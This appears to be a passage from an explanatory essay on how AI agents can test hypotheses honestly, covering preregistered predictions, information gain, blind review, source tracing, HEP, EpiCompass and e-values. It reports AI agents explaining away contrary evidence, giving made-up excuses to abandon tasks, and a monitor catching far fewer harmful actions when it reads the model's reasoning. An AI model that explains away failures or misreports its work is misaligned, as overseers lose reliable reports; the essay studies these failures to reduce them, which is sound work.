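| Log in through a separate, proven program with the stored password: "permission denied" | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.36 bits |

The agent has now recorded a 10% chance that the status page loads during a network fault. If the page loads, the agent can still write that "the connection came back for a moment", but anyone who compares that note with the table will see that the agent had rated this result unlikely under a network fault.

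Requiring an agent to state predictions also means it has to work them out, which was the hardest step for Gogleva and colleagues' models. Those models did much better when the researchers supplied the predictions, but an agent that writes its own may get them wrong. Dual-Goal prompting is a simple way of requiring predictions: it makes a model state a rule for the cases outside its guess.

Scientists call this kind of public commitment preregistration. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends it to researchers who study agents, because they can easily rerun experiments and try many set-ups without anyone noticing. Agents can rerun their own tests just as easily.

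### Tests that separate the rivals

The last column of the table shows how much each test should reduce the agent's uncertainty. Uncertainty is measurable as entropy, in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) gives a convenient form of the calculation:

expected information = total uncertainty about the result − average uncertainty about it under each hypothesis

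The term after the minus sign measures noise, which can't help separate the hypotheses. The status page has a 42% chance of loading overall, so the result has 0.98 bits of uncertainty. Under each hypothesis, 0.47 bits of that uncertainty remain, so opening the page should provide 0.51 bits of information. The result of rerunning the payment test has 0.86 bits of uncertainty, but 0.82 of them are noise, so opening the status page is about 15 times as informative. If the agent instead reran the payment test and saw three independent timeouts, its confidence in a network fault would rise to 78%, even though timeouts are common under all three hypotheses.

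Calculating how much information each experiment is expected to provide seems to work better than asking a model which experiment to run. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), a model chose among 16 experiments with hidden results. Two methods that calculated expected information from the model's beliefs extracted about 2.5 times as much information as the best prompted model, although the leading methods tied on one dataset. *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains* (2025) found that prompted models did not use earlier results when designing new experiments.

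The calculation covers only hypotheses on the agent's list. If a full disk is causing the failures and the agent hasn't thought of it, no test will be rated more informative for being able to detect it, so the list should include "something else".

The agent opens the status page, which loads. The probability of a network fault drops from 60% to 14%, and the other two hypotheses rise to 43% each. The separate login then returns "permission denied", which leaves an expired password at 87%, faulty code at 10% and a network fault at 3%.

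### Raw outputs and a reader without the hypothesis

These figures depend on reading "permission denied" correctly, but in the original story the agent blamed a proxy. It could have corrected that mistake later if it had stored the exact message beside its interpretation. *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026) describes an agent that recorded seeing a sheep on a hillside. When it later enlarged the original image, it saw that the animal was a wolf, corrected the note and changed its plan.

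*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured what an agent loses when it keeps only its interpretations. GPT-5.4 solved 19 visual puzzles without any memory. The researchers had it write lessons from the correct solutions and revise them after each puzzle. By the tenth round, it could solve only 10 of the 19 with its lessons in the context. When it instead wrote the lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle, so the loss came from repeatedly revising the lessons a puzzle at a time.

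Agents that could choose whether to keep, delete or summarise their records mostly kept the raw ones. They were about twice as accurate as agents that had to summarise, and agents that couldn't summarise at all did as well as those that could choose. Zhang and colleagues warn that raw histories grow without limit, so agents will eventually need to condense them. The experiments measured skill at puzzles, so they support keeping raw records in general but don't show how many misread observations an agent would correct.

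A stored output helps only if something rereads it without relying on the old interpretation. The debugging agent could send "permission denied" and the table of predictions to a separate instance, leaving out its notes and the current probabilities. *OpenSkill* (2026) similarly uses a fresh session to test an agent's output files, without showing it the conversation, reasoning or code behind them.

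This reader will make mistakes too, but they can't depend on a favoured hypothesis it has never seen. Suppose a result has a probability of 0.9 under one hypothesis and 0.1 under another, and the reader mislabels one result in ten at random. The likelihood ratio falls from 9 to 0.82 / 0.18, or about 4.6. The evidence is weaker but still favours the correct hypothesis on average. A reader that is a copy of the same model may still share the agent's trained habits.

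The best evidence for blind reading comes from the cybersecurity incidents, in which separate instances of Claude Mythos 5 recognised signs of the real internet that the original had explained away. In a test by Anthropic, a monitor also flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could see the model's reasoning and about 50% when it couldn't. In the internal research model's incident, though, the monitor would probably have missed the harm if the model hadn't mentioned it in its reasoning. A reviewer could get the benefit of both approaches by judging the outputs first and reading the agent's reasoning afterwards.

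### Counting each source once

An agent needs to know which entries share an origin to avoid counting repeated entries as separate evidence. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) proposes a strict rule that treats two records as independent only if they share no original source.

Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026), in *LaunderBench*, tested whether models apply such a rule. Each model read five pages about an invented fact, such as the year a town was founded. In 100 cases, all five pages traced back to the same weak source, for instance an anonymous forum post whose writer admitted to guessing. GPT-4o-mini presented the claim as established in 96 of these cases, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 never did.

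GPT-4o-mini still called the claim established in 22 of 30 cases when it received a map of which page cited which, but never did so when it received the conclusion that followed from the map. The conclusion can also get lost between steps. When asked directly, GPT-4o correctly classified 97 of the 100 cases. When the next step received only GPT-4o's written summary, 76 of the 100 answers called the claim established, and attaching GPT-4o's own classification reduced this to 3. An agent should therefore store "same source as entry 12" as a separate field rather than rely on a later reader to work it out.

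A wrong label would spread just as easily, and counting each source once discards real evidence if the errors in its reports are independent. Shao and colleagues therefore suggest testing such an instruction before adopting it, by comparing a model's Brier scores with and without it on cases with known answers.

Tracing sources can also save work. In *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026), agents that recorded what each stored verdict depended on made 37% fewer verification calls than agents that rechecked everything, and were nearly as safe. The saving depends on the agent writing down its reasons when it stores the verdict.

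### The Hypothesis Evolution Protocol

*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) combines several of these measures in the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol (HEP). An agent using HEP enters each hypothesis in a registry with a prior probability, the reason for it and an observable prediction. Later events go into a log that nobody can overwrite. The agent can change a probability only by attaching evidence, and a computed result counts only if the agent certifies that the method was sound. It can mark a hypothesis "supported" at a probability of at least 0.8 and "refuted" at 0.2 or below.

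In one run, the agent lowered a hypothesis's probability from 0.35 to 0.16 in response to a piece of evidence, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 1 to 2.8. A reader can look up the evidence and judge whether it was that strong. HEP doesn't make this comparison, because the agent states the probabilities and the registry doesn't calculate them.

The researchers gave GPT-5.5 three problems about which crystal structures a simulation favours and why. For one problem, they compared three HEP runs with three runs of an ordinary planning agent that had the same model, goal and computing tools. The planning agent spent 83% of its classified steps on tests and none on updating beliefs, whereas the HEP agent regularly updated a probability after getting evidence and then gave a verdict. This difference is partly due to the design, because only the HEP agent had a tool for recording beliefs.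 The comparison doesn't show that HEP led to more accurate conclusions.

HEP also leaves ways for an agent's belief to count toward its own confirmation. The agent certifies its own evidence, and no hypothesis with a prior above 0.7 was overturned. Those priors may have been justified, or the agent may not have tested the hypotheses rigorously enough. Hypotheses formed by merging earlier ones had an average prior of 0.81, already above the threshold for "supported". That prior reflects the evidence for the earlier hypotheses, so an agent that attached the same evidence to the merged hypothesis would count it twice. Takahara and Mizoguchi propose automatic checks or an independent auditor as the next step.

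### EpiCompass

*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes EpiCompass, a system that reduces the agent's control over how it interprets evidence. Each hypothesis is a program that predicts the result of any experiment. After each new experiment or hypothesis, the system runs the hypotheses on all the data so far and labels each result as supporting, conflicting or neutral, based on the size of the prediction error. This prevents the agent from reinterpreting a conflicting result to support the hypothesis it prefers. A language model then uses a table of these errors to divide its belief among the hypotheses.

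EpiCompass also lists results that no hypothesis explains and pairs of hypotheses that no experiment has yet distinguished. Whenever the agent proposes a hypothesis, the system generates four candidates and selects one. When the agent first tries to submit an answer, it receives the full record and can revise the answer or run more experiments.

The tests included NewtonBench, where agents have to discover altered laws of physics, and 81 problems about the speed of enzyme reactions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. All the agents had the same limits on experiments. The ordinary agent alternates between reasoning and acting, and the falsifying agent also tries to refute its hypothesis before submitting it.

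| Model | Problems | Ordinary agent | Falsifying agent | EpiCompass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Physics | 46.6 | 53.7 | 60.9 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Physics | 37.7 | 44.2 | 53.0 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | Physics | 66.5 | 66.5 | 72.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Enzymes | 64.2 | 75.3 | 79.0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Enzymes | 87.7 | 70.4 | 90.1 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | Enzymes | 69.1 | 67.9 | 85.2 |

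With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the agent recognised conflicting evidence but kept its belief in 9.5% of physics runs, down from 15.7%. Claims that its own data didn't support fell from 25.1% to 19.8%.

Yu and colleagues then removed parts of the system one after another. Removing belief updates lowered accuracy by 11 points on the enzyme problems, most of EpiCompass's gain there, but by only 3 points on the physics problems. Most of the gain in physics came from the final review and from choosing among several candidates. Agents using EpiCompass also went through more rounds before submitting, so some of the improvement may come from the extra work.

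These problems suit the method because their hypotheses are easy to write as programs and most of their data contains no noise. The debugging agent has to use rough probabilities, because a hypothesis like "the password has expired" doesn't predict the exact text of an error message.

### Falsification with e-values

An agent that can keep testing until it likes the result will eventually find support for almost anything. E-values protect against this. An e-value is a number, zero or higher, that the agent calculates from a test result and that averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis (usually that there is no effect) is true. Large e-values are evidence against the null hypothesis.

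The agent multiplies the e-values from successive tests. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) compares the product to the wealth of someone who bets against the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, the bets aren't profitable on average, so someone who starts with 1 has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. An agent that rejects the null hypothesis only when the product reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of rejecting it when it is true.

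Suppose the coding agent suspects that its latest release slowed payments. The null hypothesis is that the release made no difference. Three tests give e-values of 3, 0.5 and 8, which multiply to 12. This is below the threshold of 20, so the agent can't reject the null hypothesis yet, but it may run another test. If the fourth test gives 2, the product of all four e-values, including the unfavourable 0.5, is 24, and the agent can reject the null hypothesis.

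Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, built this method into a system called POPPER. One agent designs a test of something the hypothesis implies, and another runs it and reports a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if the null hypothesis is true. POPPER converts the p-value p into an e-value:

e = κ × p^(κ − 1), where κ is between 0 and 1

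If κ is 1/2, a p-value of 0.01 becomes an e-value of 5, and a p-value of 1 becomes 0.5. The limit on false rejections holds under three conditions:

1. If the main null hypothesis is true, the null hypothesis of every individual test must be true as well. Otherwise, the agent could reject something irrelevant and count that as support.
2. Each e-value must average at most 1 given everything the agent has already seen. POPPER's design agent therefore sees the names of tables and columns but not the data it is about to test.
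3. The decision to stop may depend only on the evidence collected so far.

The agent breaks the second condition if it reads results in light of its hypothesis. In the earlier example, a test times out with probability 0.8 during a network fault and 0.2 otherwise. The null hypothesis is that the network works. A timeout has an e-value of 4 and any other result has an e-value of 1/4, so the average under the null hypothesis is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1/4 = 1. For the product of the e-values to pass 20, the agent needs three more timeouts than other results. If the network works, the chance of that ever happening is (0.2 / 0.8)³, or 1.6%. But if the agent misreads half of the other results as timeouts, it sees a timeout 60% of the time, and the average e-value rises to 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 1/4 = 2.5. If it keeps testing, it is then certain to reject the null hypothesis eventually, even though the network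 works.

Huang and colleagues tested POPPER on three datasets that they had shuffled to remove any real effect, aiming to falsely reject at most 10% of the null hypotheses. POPPER falsely rejected 10.3%, 8.2% and 8.5%. When they removed a model that checked whether each test was relevant, which helps to meet the first condition, the rates rose to between 13% and 34%. The rate also exceeded the target on two of the datasets when a language model estimated likelihood ratios directly. With a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, POPPER falsely rejected 78% of the null hypotheses on one dataset. All these models are old, but the results show that the guarantee depends on how well the agents design and interpret the tests.

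Rejecting "no difference" also doesn't show which rival explanation is right, and trying to refute a hypothesis doesn't by itself produce a better one. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, the falsifying agent, adapted from POPPER, did worse than the ordinary agent on the enzyme problems with two of the three models.

### Permission to stop, and training

An agent with an impossible task may look for a reading of the evidence that lets it continue. Anthropic tested a simple remedy on the internal research model from the cybersecurity incidents. It told the model that it could end the task with a command, without penalty, if a failure in the environment had made the task impossible and the model gave a valid reason. The model always ended the task within four turns when restarted from the point where it found that its target had shut down. It did so within ten turns in 40% of runs when restarted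 from the later point where it was considering whether the internet was real.

The option therefore worked better before the model started building an explanation for carrying on. The obvious risk is that the model would abandon tasks it could have completed, and Anthropic didn't report how often this would have happened. Among the training episodes of Claude Mythos 5 that Anthropic flagged for biased reasoning, 18.6% involved a made-up excuse to give up. Another 10.5% involved explaining away failures, for example by dismissing a failed test as an unrelated glitch, much as the coding agent did.

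A milder way for the coding agent to stop is to report that it hasn't established the cause. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) builds this in. Language models can propose checks and examine the evidence, but an ordinary program computes the verdict and marks any failed or unavailable check as "not verified".

Training can also reduce the bias itself. Anthropic has training tasks with a legitimate obstacle that makes them impossible, and it rewards the model only for accepting failure without trying to get around the obstacle. It continued training a partly trained Mythos 5 with a broader set of such tasks, then compared it with the released model on simulated scenarios held out from training. A second model scored biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where lower is better:

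| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Partly trained model from which both versions came | 5.2 |
| Released Mythos 5 | 4.1 |
| Version with more of these training tasks | 2.8 |

Anthropic had left early versions of the tasks out of the released model's training, partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy. It now considers that a mistake and doubts that the tasks caused the laziness. The comparison used one training run per version, so variation between runs may explain part of the difference.

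### How much a design can change

In a large study of scientific agents, Ríos-García and colleagues found that the scaffold (the software and instructions around the model) explained only 1.5% of the variance. This is a serious objection to relying on better scaffolds. Takahara and Mizoguchi accept that the model matters most, and their own results are consistent with this. With HEP, GPT-5.5 resolved every hypothesis it proposed, while GPT-5.4-mini left 36% of its own open.

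However, a share of variance depends on what the researchers compared. If the scaffolds in a study are similar, they can't explain much of the variance, even if a different scaffold might be useful. In the physics results for the ordinary agent and EpiCompass, the choice of scaffold accounts for about 25% of the variance among the six scores and the choice of model for about 72%. These scores are averages over many problems, which removes most of the random variation, so the 25% isn't directly comparable with the 1.5%. The results still show that a scaffold can matter when it changes how an agent handles evidence. Someone who already uses the best model available may also have little to change except the scaffold.

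The opposite danger is an agent that doubts everything. Suppose a result favours one hypothesis by 9 to 1, but the agent treats every result as having a 50% chance of being random. The ratio falls to (0.45 + 0.25) / (0.05 + 0.25), or about 2.3, and the agent needs roughly three such results to become as confident as one should have made it. In Jiao and colleagues' experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never presented a poorly sourced claim as established, but it also declined to present 21% of the well-supported claims as established. GPT-5.5 avoided the same errors and held back on only 4% of the well-supported claims, so an agent can be cautious about weak claims without doubting as many strong ones.

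Another check is worth making only if it could change what the agent does, and if the expected benefit of that change outweighs the time and effort of checking. The debugging agent is 87% confident that the password has expired. Replacing it takes five minutes and is easy to undo. Even a perfect check would save only 13% of those five minutes on average, or about 40 seconds, so a check that takes three minutes isn't worthwhile. The agent should write down that the payment test will pass with probability 0.9 if the password was the cause and 0.1 if it wasn't, then replace the password and rerun the test. If the test passes, the agent can be 98% confident that the password was the cause. If the next step were to delete customer records, a 13% chance of being wrong would justify much more checking.
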